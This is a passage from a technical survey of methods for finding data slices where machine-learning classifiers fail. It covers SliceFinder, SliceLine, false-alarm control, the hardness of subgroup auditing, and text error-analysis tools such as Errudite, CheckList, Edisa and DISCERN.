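Only the second formula includes the numbers of rows, |S| and |R|. A trivial gap can be statistically significant if the slice has a million rows, and a slice of five rows can have a large effect size by chance, so SliceFinder requires a slice to pass both tests. Suppose the 10,000 images from the earlier example were rows in a table, with a column marking the 100 rare ones. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the rare slice has an effect size of 0.52 and a t of 4.4, so it would pass both.

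The search goes through the combinations level by level:

1. Start with all slices defined by a single condition.
2. Set aside those whose effect size is below a threshold *T*, which the user chooses.
3. Test the rest for significance, largest first, and report those that pass. Stop once there are *k* of them.
4. Add one more condition to the slices that failed either test, skipping any combination that lies inside a slice already reported, and repeat.

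Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree that splits the rows by where the mistakes are. A tree divides the data into non-overlapping pieces, so it can return at most one of two overlapping error slices. When the team planted error slices by giving random labels to chosen groups of rows, the level-by-level search recovered them more accurately than the tree, and ordinary clustering did worst.

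They then applied SliceFinder to a model that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The largest slice it reported was married people, with 14,065 rows and an effect size of 0.58. The next largest were husbands (12,463 rows) and wives (1,406 rows), most of whom are also in the married slice. SliceFinder removes a slice as redundant if its description adds a condition to one already reported, but it cannot detect that "husband" implies "married". The other two slices were people with particular amounts of capital gains. They had only 94 and 67 rows but effect sizes of about 0.9.

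### SliceLine

SliceFinder stops as soon as it has *k* slices, so a worse slice may remain undiscovered at a deeper level. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, replaced the two tests with a single score and designed a search that guarantees finding the slices with the highest scores. The score of a slice S is

score = w × (e_S / e − 1) − (1 − w) × (n / |S| − 1)

Here e_S is the average error on the slice, e is the average error on the whole table, n is the number of rows in the table and |S| is the number in the slice. The first bracket raises the score of slices with a high average error, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. SliceLine returns the *K* highest-scoring slices among those that score above 0 and contain at least 32 rows or 1% of the table, whichever is larger.

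Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes on an invented table of 1,000 loan applications. Two columns record whether the customer is new and whether the application came in online or at a branch.

| Slice | Rows | Errors | Error rate | Score, w = 0.95 | Score, w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| New customers | 300 | 60 | 20% | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Online | 400 | 55 | 13.75% | 0.28 | −0.09 |
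| New customers, online | 100 | 40 | 40% | 2.40 | 0 |
| New customers, branch | 200 | 20 | 10% | −0.20 | −1.00 |

New customers who apply online have four times the average error rate, so the first bracket is 3. They make up a tenth of the table, so the second bracket is 9. With w at 0.95, the score is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 9 = 2.40, the highest in the table. With w at 0.75, the score falls to 0, and the best slice is the broader group of all new customers.

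SliceFinder would treat this table differently. With *T* at 0.4, it would report new customers, whose effect size is 0.44, and then skip every combination inside that slice. The user would not learn that new customers who apply at a branch have an ordinary error rate and that the excess errors all come from those who apply online. Sagadeeva and Boehm raise the general objection that SliceFinder's rule may hide the most interesting slices. With *T* at 0.5, however, SliceFinder would pass over new customers as a whole and report those who apply online, whose effect size is 0.86.

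SliceLine's results also depend on how w is set. A slice cannot contain more than all of the errors, so e_S / e is at most n / |S|, and no slice can score above 0 when w is 0.5, the default in the published pseudocode. Sagadeeva and Boehm used 0.95 in most of their experiments. Even then, a small slice scores above 0 only if its share of the errors exceeds its share of the rows by about five percentage points. The rare slice of 100 images has 1% of the rows and 2.9% of the errors, so it would score −3.1. SliceLine would report it only if w were above 0.98.

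SliceLine avoids scoring every combination by first calculating the highest score each one could have. Adding a condition can only remove rows, so a combination has no more rows or errors than any of the slices it combines. In the loan table, the classifier made 60 errors on new customers and 55 on online applications, so it made at most 55 on new customers who applied online. If that group had exactly 55 rows, all of them errors, its score would be 7.7. This is higher than any score found so far, so SliceLine has to check the actual rows. If the highest possible score is below that of the current *K*-th slice, SliceLine can discard the combination and all narrower ones built from it without missing a top-*K* slice. It can also discard every combination that includes a value found in fewer rows than the minimum slice size.

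This made exact search practical on some large tables. On a census table of about 32,600 rows and 14 columns, the search always finished within 68 seconds. On 192 million rows from the advertising company Criteo, only 209 of 75.6 million column values met the minimum size, and a cluster of computers searched combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes. On three other datasets, where columns were numerous or strongly correlated, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions, so the guarantee covers only combinations up to that length. SliceLine is now a built-in function of Apache SystemDS, a machine learning system.

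### False alarms

A search that checks thousands of slices will find some that look bad by chance. With 20 yes/no attributes, there are 40 slices defined by one condition, 760 defined by two and 9,120 defined by three, for a total of 9,920. If the model were equally accurate on all of them, testing each at the 5% level would still flag 496 on average. Many of the flagged slices would overlap, so the false alarms would tend to cluster and look like a consistent pattern.

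The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each slice would then need a p-value (the probability of so large a gap arising by chance) below about 0.000005. The rare slice, with its 30% error rate, would miss this cutoff under Welch's test, which gives a p-value of about 0.00002. It would pass easily under an exact binomial test, which suits yes/no errors better and gives about 0.00000002. The correction can therefore still detect real failures, but it can discard them if the test is a poor fit.

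SliceFinder uses alpha-investing instead. The procedure starts with a budget for false alarms and spends some of it on each test. Each significant result adds to the budget, and each failed test loses the amount spent on it. This keeps the expected number of false discoveries below a chosen fraction, such as 5%, of the expected number of all discoveries. Unlike Bonferroni, alpha-investing doesn't require knowing the number of tests in advance, so it suits a search that may stop at any time. SliceFinder spends its entire budget on each test because the largest slices come first and are thought most likely to be real. An early failure therefore leaves nothing for later tests. Chung and colleagues compared alpha-investing with Bonferroni and another standard correction on the census data, but their text gives conflicting accounts of which produced more false discoveries.

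*AutoSlicer* (2022) also uses p-values to guide the search, extending the slices with the smallest p-values first and dropping those below a minimum size.

SliceLine has no significance test. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely because the slices must be fairly large, the method returns only a few and people inspect them. This argument is weaker for small tables. If a model is wrong on 10% of every kind of row, about two of every 1,000 slices of 100 rows would contain 20 or more errors by chance. In a table of 1,000 rows, each of these would score about 0.5 with w set to 0.95, which is enough to qualify. Inspection may not help, because a slice in a table always has a readable description, even if its high error rate is due to chance.

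A more reliable check is to search one part of the data and test the results on another. If the search returns ten slices, the fresh data needs only ten tests, which at the 5% level produce at most 0.5 false alarms on average instead of 496. However, splitting the data leaves fewer examples of each slice for both the search and the tests. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) combines this check with decoys, which are attributes whose values are shuffled at random, to test error patterns in language models.

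Embedding methods have the same problem, although they don't produce a list of hypotheses to count. Spotlight looks for a region with high loss, so the loss it reports will tend to be higher than the loss on new examples from that region. Alpha-investing is hard to apply to a region that moves continuously, but testing on a fresh sample works as well as it does for tabular data, because the final region is a fixed rule for which examples belong.

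### How few examples a rare slice supplies

No search method can get around the small number of test examples in a rare slice. The 30% error rate on the 100 rare images among 10,000 has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 21% to 39%. A slice that makes up 0.1% of the data has only about ten examples, which raises the standard error to 14.5 points. If the true error rate is 30%, there is a 15% chance that the model gets at most one of the ten wrong, and the slice then looks no worse than average for a model with a 10% overall error rate.

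Combining conditions quickly leads to slices this small. If three independent attributes each apply to a tenth of the rows, only one row in a thousand has all three. Collecting 100 such rows would take about 100,000 test examples.

Large slices can be found with much less data. Chung and colleagues ran SliceFinder on 1/128 of the census data and recovered most of the slices it had found in the full data. Sampling at that rate would leave, on average, fewer than one of the 100 rare images.

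When a test finds no failures in a slice, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If a model fails on a share *p* of the slice, the probability that it makes no mistakes on *n* independent examples from it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* shows that, after *n* examples without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

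| Examples without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the rule gives 30%) |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that the failure rate in a slice is below 1% takes about 300 examples from that slice, all classified correctly. If the slice makes up 0.1% of the data, one needs about 300,000 randomly drawn test examples, or some way of collecting 300 from the slice directly. This calculation assumes that someone chose the slice before looking at the results, so the 1% limit no longer holds if a search picked the slice because it had no errors.

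This limit applies fully to embedding methods. A good embedding can group rare examples that no column identifies, but it cannot increase their number.

### Auditing every subgroup can be computationally hard

With at most three conditions per slice, a computer can check all 9,920 slices in the example. Without that limit, each of the 20 attributes can be "yes", "no" or left out, which gives about 3.5 billion slices, and each further attribute triples the number. SliceLine's pruning often avoids most of this work, but could some algorithm always avoid it?

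*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) showed that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can search every subgroup in general. The paper addresses models that look fair on every group an auditor checks but not on combinations of those groups. Suppose half of a population is black and half white, half of each is male, and a classifier accepts only black men and white women. It accepts 50% of men, women, black people and white people, but rejects every black woman.

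Their auditor has a class G of possible subgroups, such as all conjunctions of protected attributes. For each group, the violation is

(share of the population in the group) × |acceptance rate in the group − overall acceptance rate|

The auditor must find a group whose violation is above a limit, if one exists. Kearns and colleagues define a second version for false positive rates, in which group size counts only people whose true label is negative. Because violations are weighted by group size, rare slices produce only small ones, as in Kim and colleagues' test for multiaccuracy.

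They proved that this audit is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a standard problem in learning theory. In that problem, an algorithm receives examples with yes/no labels. If some function in a class predicts the labels better than a coin flip by a given margin, the algorithm must find a function that also beats a coin flip, though perhaps by a smaller margin. "Agnostic" means that the labels need not follow any function in the class.

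The link is that the classifier's decisions can serve as the labels. Suppose the classifier accepts half of all applicants but 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of them. The violation is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Guessing "accepted" for members and "rejected" for everyone else would be right 62% of the time, so finding the group gives a predictor that beats a coin flip. Conversely, any rule from the class that predicts the decisions with 62% accuracy defines a group, either its "yes" cases or its "no" cases, with a violation of at least 0.06.

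Learning theorists had already shown that agnostic learning is hard for conjunctions of yes/no attributes and for linear threshold functions, which define a group by whether a weighted sum of attributes exceeds a cutoff. Auditing these classes is therefore hard too. For some data distributions, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

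The result requires that the class G include the complement of each of its groups, which Kearns and colleagues regard as a mild assumption. The equivalence is stated for classifiers that accept exactly half of the population (or, in the false positive version, half of those with negative labels). It covers acceptance rates, false positive rates and, by symmetry, false negative rates, but not overall accuracy. Replacing "accepted" with "misclassified" gives much the same search problem, but the classifier would then have to be wrong half of the time, and few are. Most importantly, the hardness result is worst-case, so it leaves open how difficult the audit is on any particular dataset.

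For violations as defined above, collecting enough data is much easier than searching it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 738 examples are enough to estimate the share of the population that belongs to one group and is misclassified, to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. About 2,580 are enough for all 9,920 groups at once. But this precision is too coarse to detect the rare slice, whose extra errors amount to 0.2% of the data.

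Kearns and colleagues argue that the equivalence also helps auditors, because practitioners routinely use methods such as logistic regression and neural networks on learning problems that are hard in the worst case. Any method that solves the learning problem on a given dataset also solves the audit there. They tested this on 1,994 US communities, using 122 features to predict which had high rates of violent crime. Their auditor used linear regression to search for groups defined by 18 attributes, most of them related to race. By alternating between the auditor and a learner that responded to its findings, they produced a range of classifiers. One had a 12% error rate and a worst detected violation of 0.025, while another had a 21% error rate and no detected violation. Always predicting low crime would give an error rate of about 30%.

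The results support the claim that heuristics can be useful. Anyone can check the error rate of a group that a heuristic returns, but a heuristic that returns nothing may have missed a bad group. The zero in the crime experiment means that linear regression found no violation, and Kearns and colleagues measured it on the data they used for training. The 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* still describes the problem as hard in the worst case but tractable with standard heuristics.

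Embedding methods are also subject to this limit, but they don't guarantee anything that it rules out. Spotlight and Domino search for high-error regions without guaranteeing that they find the worst one. Kim and colleagues' auditor is a simple learning algorithm fitted to a classifier's errors, so it closely resembles the heuristic auditor in the crime experiment. If any of these methods finds no error slice, that doesn't prove that none exists.

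### Why data alone cannot show which feature is spurious

Some researchers want to use discovered groups to train a model that ignores spurious correlations. This requires knowing which feature is spurious. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that inputs and labels alone are not in general enough to identify it.

They consider data pooled from several environments, such as hospitals or time periods, without a record of which example came from where. An invariant feature is a direct cause of the label, so its relationship to the label stays the same in every environment. The relationship of a spurious feature changes. Their example has two yes/no features, X₁ and X₂, and two environments of equal size. In the pooled data, X₁ matches the label 75% of the time and X₂ matches it 85% of the time. Two different processes could have produced this:

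| | How often X₁ matches the label | How often X₂ matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Process A, X₁ invariant | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 90% in the other |
| Process B, X₂ invariant | 80% in one, 70% in the other | 85% in both environments |

The two processes produce exactly the same pooled distribution, including how often both features match the label (63.75%). No algorithm given only this distribution can tell them apart, however much data it has. Under process A, a model should ignore X₂, and the group to worry about is the 15% of examples in which X₂ disagrees with the label. Under process B, it should ignore X₁, and the group to worry about is the 25% in which X₁ disagrees. Lin and colleagues show that for any distribution produced by invariant and spurious features, a different set of invariant features would produce the same distribution.

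They also tested this on images of handwritten digits colored red or green. In one dataset, the label depended on the digit's shape and color was spurious. In the other, they swapped the roles. In the test data, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. They compared ordinary training with two methods that try to correct for spurious features without environment labels. EIIL infers the environments from a first model's behavior, and LfF gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong. IRM, which looks for features that work equally well in every environment, received the true environment labels.

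| Training method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, color spurious | Test accuracy, shape spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL matched IRM on the first dataset because its built-in assumptions favored shape, and it failed on the second for the same reason.

The proof assumes that an algorithm is given only inputs and labels. Lin and colleagues' method also uses another variable, such as each example's date or location, to infer the environments. They derive conditions that this variable must satisfy and show that the method fails without them. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as IRM with the true environment labels.

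The theorem still allows a slice discovery method to find where a particular model fails. Anyone with labeled examples can count a model's errors on red and green digits, whichever feature is spurious. The data can't show which feature the model should use, however. In the X-ray example, a search could find that a classifier misses collapsed lungs without drains, but we need medical knowledge to tell that the drain is a result of treatment and not a sign of the disease itself.

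Embedding methods face this limit whenever someone uses their groups to decide what a model should ignore. A classifier's own features come from the same inputs and labels, so they add no outside evidence. CLIP adds information from its captions, which can help name an attribute, but a caption that mentions a drain does not show whether a classifier should rely on it. Lin and colleagues point out that several methods for retraining on inferred groups work only if the first model relies heavily on the spurious feature, which may not be true.

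## Error analysis tools for text classifiers

A sentence has no columns to search, as a table does, but it has any number of attributes, such as its length, topic and words. Before large language models, most researchers who studied the mistakes of text models relied on people to guess which attributes mattered. They studied models for tasks such as sentiment analysis (judging whether a review is positive), toxicity detection (judging whether a comment is abusive), entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another), and question answering (finding the words in a passage that answer a question).

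Researchers usually analyzed a text classifier's errors by reading a sample of them and sorting them into categories by hand. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten papers that did this. The samples ranged from 50 to 200 errors, averaged 85.5, and often covered less than 5% of a model's errors. If 10% of 85 sampled errors fall into some category, its true share could plausibly be from 4% to 16%. A sample of errors also leaves out the inputs that the model got right, so it can mislead in the same way as the zebra example.

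Newer tools automate parts of this work, and they differ mainly in how much the person still has to supply.

### Testing a person's hypothesis

Errudite, Wu and colleagues' tool, requires the most from its user, who must turn a hypothesis into an exact query. For example, "The model is bad at long questions" might become a query for questions of more than 20 words. Queries can refer to the question, the passage, the correct answer and the model's answer, and to attributes such as length, part of speech, named-entity type (person, date, organization) and the share of words two texts have in common. Errudite runs the query on the whole dataset, including the examples the model got right.

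Wu and colleagues demonstrated it on BiDAF, a neural network that answers a question by picking out a stretch of text from a passage. The questions came from SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. A common belief about BiDAF was that it knows a "who" question calls for a person but picks the wrong one when the passage mentions several. Wu and colleagues call the other candidates distractors. They found 192 mistakes that fit this description, 5.7% of all of BiDAF's errors, which seems to support the belief. The picture changed when they added the correct answers and applied the conditions one at a time:

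| Questions included | Share that BiDAF answered exactly |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
| The correct answer is a named entity | 80% |
| The passage also contains a distractor | 79% |
| BiDAF's answer is an entity of the right type | 88% |

The last figure overstates BiDAF's accuracy, because it leaves out every question on which the model chose the wrong type of entity. The comparison between 80% and 79% is more informative. The 80% group contains the 79% group, so the gap between questions with and without distractors must be somewhat larger than one point, but distractors do not seem to be a major weakness.

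Errudite also has rewrite rules, which make the same change to every example in a group. Wu and colleagues replaced BiDAF's wrong answer with the symbol "#" in each of the 192 passages and ran the model again. BiDAF gave the correct answer in 91 cases and a different wrong answer, almost always another distractor, in 56. In the remaining 45 it chose the "#", so something other than the distractor must have caused those mistakes. The 91 corrected answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because removing a wrong answer leaves the model with its second choice, which may be right whatever caused the original mistake.

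Ten people who had built question-answering models, four graduate students and six industry researchers or engineers, tried Errudite in 90-minute sessions. They first tried to reproduce error categories from the original BiDAF paper, which were based on 50 mistakes labeled by hand. One category was "imprecise answer boundaries", meaning that the model found roughly the right words but started or stopped in the wrong place. Participants rated their confidence that their queries matched this category at 4.8 out of 5 on average. Yet the resulting groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all of BiDAF's errors. The smallest group came from a participant who required a high overlap with the correct answer. Another participant allowed the answer to be off by up to two words on either side, which covered 22.1% of the errors.

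This result also matters for slice discovery, because it shows that a short description can seem clear to everyone and still pick out very different groups of examples. A method that returns only a phrase leaves its reader to decide which examples the phrase covers.

In the second part of the study, participants explored BiDAF freely. Each reported at least one finding (2.1 on average), and they rated findings as much easier to reach with Errudite than with their existing methods (4.9 out of 5). Those who had believed the distractor explanation rejected or revised it. However, the study had no comparison group, and participants rated the importance and correctness of their own findings.

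CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, asks a person for expectations about how a model should behave. The tester works through a grid. The rows are capabilities that a language model or classifier should have, such as handling negation or recognizing names, and the columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels, such as "The food was not good" for a sentiment classifier.
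- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing one city's name with another.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the prediction a known way. Adding "I hated it" to a review, for example, should not make the prediction more positive.

CheckList uses templates with blanks to turn each test idea into many test sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues had 18 people with experience in language processing spend two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

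Errudite's users must form their hypotheses in advance. To help with this, *iSEA* (2022) automatically extracts error-prone groups, based on the words they contain, and offers them to the user as first hypotheses. CheckList's grid also helps people think of groups to check, but it is meant for building new test sets, whereas iSEA searches existing errors.

### Browsing and searching

Other tools mainly help users explore a model's behavior, but users still have to decide which examples or groups to examine. The Language Interpretability Tool, which Google researchers released in 2020, runs in a web browser. It displays a model's predictions on individual examples and its scores on groups of them, and a user can edit an example to see how the prediction changes. Robustness Gym (2021) is a software toolkit that combines several kinds of evaluation, including tests on subgroups, altered inputs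 and adversarial attacks.

*SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) reduced that burden with an interactive display that shows the groups of inputs on which a classifier has high error and describes them in ordinary language. The user no longer has to propose the groups but must judge whether the descriptions are accurate.

Tools can also search the words themselves for patterns in the errors. Each word can be treated as a yes/no column, so the methods for tables apply. The risk of false alarms applies too, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives about 50 million pairs. In *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (2023), Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues look for word patterns that separate a classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes. Their method, PREMISE, uses the minimum description length principle: it keeps a pattern only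 if the pattern shortens the description of the data by more than the length needed to state the pattern. This keeps the list short and free of near-duplicates. They report that PREMISE recovered the true patterns in tests where these were known, even when errors were rare and the vocabulary was large.

In AdaTest (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), a person starts with a topic and a few example tests, and a language model proposes more. The software runs them on the model under test and lists the likely failures first. The person keeps the valid failures, discards the rest and asks for more like them. Ribeiro and Lundberg reported that this made both experts and non-experts five to ten times more effective at finding bugs than existing approaches. The number of bugs found does not measure a slice's error rate, because the process deliberately steers toward sentences that the model under test gets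 wrong, and failures can be far more common among the tests than among real inputs.

### Edisa and the DEIM benchmark

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) brought slice discovery itself to text classifiers. It proposed a method, Edisa, and a benchmark, DEIM, for comparing Edisa with other methods.

Edisa, like Domino, is a mixture model. It uses three lists of numbers for each example. Z is the embedding, reduced to 128 numbers. 𝒴 is the classifier's probability for each class. E is the error distance:

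E = Y − 𝒴

Here Y is the true label, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a comment is toxic and the classifier gives "not toxic" a probability of 0.9 and "toxic" 0.1. Then Y is (0, 1) and E is (−0.9, 0.9). If the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, E would be (−0.55, 0.55), a much smaller error.

Each slice Sⱼ has a share of the data and three Gaussian distributions, one for each list. Edisa scores how well an example *d* fits a slice as

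L(d, Sⱼ) = P(Sⱼ) · P(Z | Sⱼ)^γ · P(E | Sⱼ)^λ_E · P(𝒴 | Sⱼ)^λ_𝒴

The three exponents set the weight of each list. Edisa fits the slices by expectation-maximization and assigns each example to the slice with the highest score. A slice is an error slice if the classifier's accuracy on it is below a threshold.

Domino treats the label and the prediction as categories, while every distribution in Edisa is Gaussian. Edisa loses no information about the label, because E and 𝒴 add up to Y. Hua and colleagues found that the all-Gaussian model worked over a much wider range of settings and was easier to tune, but it is still sensitive to γ. On a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, it flagged 38 examples with γ at 0.15 but only one with γ at 1, and the classifier had labeled that one correctly.

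Edisa can also flag new, unlabeled examples as error-prone if they fall in an error slice. E is unknown for these examples, so Edisa computes its probability for each possible label and adds up the results.

#### Discover

The first part of DEIM measures the share of flagged examples that the classifier got wrong. Hua and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on each of nine datasets covering grammar, paraphrase, question answering, sentiment, entailment and toxicity. They compared Edisa with Domino, with a rule that flags the classifier's least confident predictions, and with random choice. The table shows averages over the nine datasets.

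| Classifier | Edisa | Domino | Least confident | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.3% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 31.2% |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 31.6% |
| ELECTRA | 51.2% | 37.7% | 47.3% | 18.1% |

Edisa beat Domino in 25 of the 27 settings. Against the simple confidence rule it won 19, tied three and lost five.

Much of Edisa's accuracy also seems to come from the classifier's confidence. On QNLI, a dataset that tests whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, 57.8% of the examples flagged by a version of Edisa that used only the classifier's probabilities were actual mistakes. Adding the error distance raised this to 58.0%, and then adding the embedding raised it to 60.1%. Only the embedding contains information about what the sentences have in common, so most of this score reflects how well Edisa predicts mistakes, not how sensibly it groups them.

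#### Explain

The second part of DEIM tests whether the slices correspond to attributes that a person can name. Hua and colleagues wrote functions for 38 features. Three concern the surface of the text (length, word frequency and foreign words). Sixteen are grammatical, such as negation, passive voice, comparisons and long-distance dependencies. The other 19 concern content, such as the gender or religion of the people in the text, its emotional tone and the number of places mentioned.

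For each error slice, they ran a permutation test on each feature, comparing the difference between the feature's average inside and outside the slice with the differences that random shuffling produces. A feature counts as an explanation if it is more common inside the slice and the p-value is below 0.05. One of their scores is the share of features that pass in at least one slice. With 20 error slices, a feature unrelated to the errors could pass in at least one up to 64% of the time, and Hua and colleagues do not describe a correction for this. Their summary score combines this share with the share of a slice that has the feature and the share of the feature's errors that the slice contains. Edisa's summary score was 21.7 and Domino's was 20.3.

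They also tested whether each method could find known targets. They took the misclassified sentences with one feature, such as negation, mixed them with an equal number of random sentences, and checked how many of the targets ended up in error slices. Edisa recovered 59.1% of them on average and Domino 53.5%. Precision, the share of returned sentences that were targets, was about 19% for both methods. This is puzzling because half of each mixture was targets, so a random selection should reach about 50%. They may have calculated precision differently from how they describe it.

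This test comes closer than the rest of DEIM to scoring the recovery of known slices, but its targets are not error slices in the usual sense. They include only sentences with negation that the classifier got wrong, so the test does not show that the classifier does worse on sentences with negation. The feature tests on real slices are similarly limited because they detect attributes that accompany errors without showing that those attributes cause them. DEIM therefore mostly scores correlates of error. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ijner and colleagues, 2025) later scored the recovery of human-labeled toxicity slices.

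#### Improve

The third part tests whether the flagged examples are useful. The most direct use is to flip the classifier's prediction on each of them. In a two-class task, this corrects every wrong prediction but makes every correct one wrong, so it helps only if the classifier got more than half of the flagged examples wrong. On QNLI, Edisa flagged 313 of 5,463 test examples for the BERT classifier, which had got 188 of them wrong and 125 right. Flipping them all should add 63 correct predictions and raise accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points. Hua and colleagues report a gain of 1.13 points.

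| Classifier | Edisa, all nine datasets | Domino, all nine datasets | Edisa, six datasets without toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +2.8 points | +2.6 points | +0.4 points |
| RoBERTa | +2.9 points | +0.2 points | +0.5 points |
| ELECTRA | −0.2 points | −0.6 points | +0.1 points |

Almost all of the gain comes from two toxicity datasets, one about gender and one about race, where flipping raised the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa by 9.6 to 13.5 points. Those classifiers barely worked, getting 40% to 45% of randomly chosen comments wrong on a task with only two possible answers. ELECTRA got only 12% and 16% of random comments from the same datasets wrong, and flipping lowered its accuracy by 4.2 and 1.0 points. Flipping is therefore useful for checking how accurately a method flags mistakes, but the results give little reason to use it on a classifier that already works well.

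Withholding predictions on the flagged examples worked more consistently. It raised accuracy on the remaining examples by an average of 3.1 points, 1.4 points more than withholding the same number of least confident predictions. In a test on QNLI, choosing new training examples with Edisa also made BERT improve faster than choosing them at random or by low confidence, although the low-confidence method had caught up once each had used about 16,000 examples.

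### Turning clusters into descriptions

DEIM can explain a slice only with features from its fixed list. Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, had language models write the descriptions instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Cluster the validation texts of each class by their embeddings, and keep the clusters on which the classifier's error rate is above its overall rate. Clusters typically contain 10 to 60 texts.
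2. Ask one language model, GPT-3.5, for a one-line description of what the texts in a cluster share.
3. Ask a second model, Mixtral, whether the description fits each text inside the cluster and texts outside it.
4. Show the first model which outside texts the description wrongly covered, and ask for a more precise one. Repeat up to five times, until the description fits more than 80% of the texts inside and less than 20% of those outside.
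5. Use the description to generate new training examples, or to pick unlabeled texts for people to label, and retrain the classifier.

Steps 3 and 4 distinguish DISCERN from tools such as SEAL, which describe each cluster once. The refinement can be slight. For a cluster of news stories about internet regulation, the first description already mentioned legal and regulatory challenges in the technology sector, and the final one mainly added that the articles debate them. The thresholds check only whether a description matches the cluster, so a description can pass even if the classifier does well on other texts that fit it.

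Menon and Srivastava retrained a small classifier, DistilBERT, with 1,000 generated examples. They compared DISCERN's examples with those generated from the cluster's texts alone and from the unrefined description.

| Dataset | Before | Texts only | First description | DISCERN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types (TREC) | 58.5% | 78.0% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| News topics (AG News) | 75.8% | 80.7% | 81.0% | 83.4% |
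| Sentiment of Covid tweets | 47.7% | 48.1% | 48.6% | 49.1% |

Most of the improvement on TREC came without any description. Among the individual datasets, DISCERN's advantage was statistically significant only for news topics. Results for a larger classifier, RoBERTa, were less stable. On Covid tweets, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 55.1% to 47.6% after retraining with DISCERN's examples, and the other two approaches also lowered it.

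All the scores may also be too high. Menon and Srivastava measured accuracy on the validation set that they had clustered, and their prompts for new training examples included texts from the failing clusters. The classifier may therefore have been retrained on close imitations of its test texts. The same concern applies to their finding that the median error rate on failing clusters of Covid tweets fell from 72.7% to 27.8%.

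Using the descriptions to choose real texts for labeling worked better than choosing at random, at least on TREC and the Covid tweets. Choosing the texts on which the classifier was least confident mostly worked better still.

Menon and Srivastava also tested the descriptions on people. They showed 24 crowd workers either DISCERN's description of a failing cluster or sample texts from it, then asked them to decide whether new texts belonged to the cluster. Workers given descriptions were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those given samples, and took slightly less time (177 seconds against 185). They also rated the information as more helpful (3.83 against 3.00), a difference that was only marginally significant. The paper reports no significance test for the difference in accuracy. The task measured whether people could recognize members of a cluster, which is easier than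 predicting whether the classifier will get a new text wrong.

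## Methods that describe candidate failures in words and then test them

SEAL and DISCERN find a cluster first and then describe it. Newer methods reverse the order. They start from a list of attributes or hypotheses in words, such as "zebra with a person nearby", find every example that fits each one, and measure the model's error rate on those examples. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) call the two orders "slice-then-tag" and "tag-then-slice" in *HiBug2*.

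Describing a group in words first deals with the zebra problem described earlier, in which a cluster contains only a group's failures, because the description also covers examples the classifier got right. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection to clustering in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*

Methods that describe candidate failures before testing them have the same weakness as audits such as *Gender Shades*, because they never test a failure that nobody proposes. Clustering can at least group examples whose common feature nobody had thought of.

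The results also depend on how accurately examples are matched to the descriptions. Suppose a labeling model recognizes 90 of the 100 rare images in the 10,000-image example and wrongly adds 2% of the other 9,900. The classifier's error rate on the resulting 288 images is about 16%, compared with 30% on the true slice. The slice would no longer meet Domino's 10-point margin for an error slice.

### Collecting every example that fits

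SemSlicer, a tool by Yang and colleagues, relies on a person to propose a group of inputs, then automatically finds the texts that belong to it. For example, someone might suspect that a toxicity classifier wrongly flags harmless comments about Muslims. A keyword search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. SemSlicer instead turns the criterion "about Muslims" into a yes/no question and has GPT-4 answer it for eight sample texts. It then gives these answers as examples to Flan-T5, a smaller and cheaper model, which answers the question for every text in the dataset.

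Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups in four text datasets whose members were already labeled. They scored each slice by F1, which is high only if the slice includes most of the right texts and few wrong ones. The best fully automatic setup averaged 71.6%, and the average rose to 75.9% when one of the researchers also wrote and edited the instructions. The automatic scores ranged from 97.0% for book reviews to 29.8% for comments about men. Faulty labels may explain some of the low scores. The team reread 40 comments that SemSlicer had included and the human annotators had not, and judged that 24 of them belonged.

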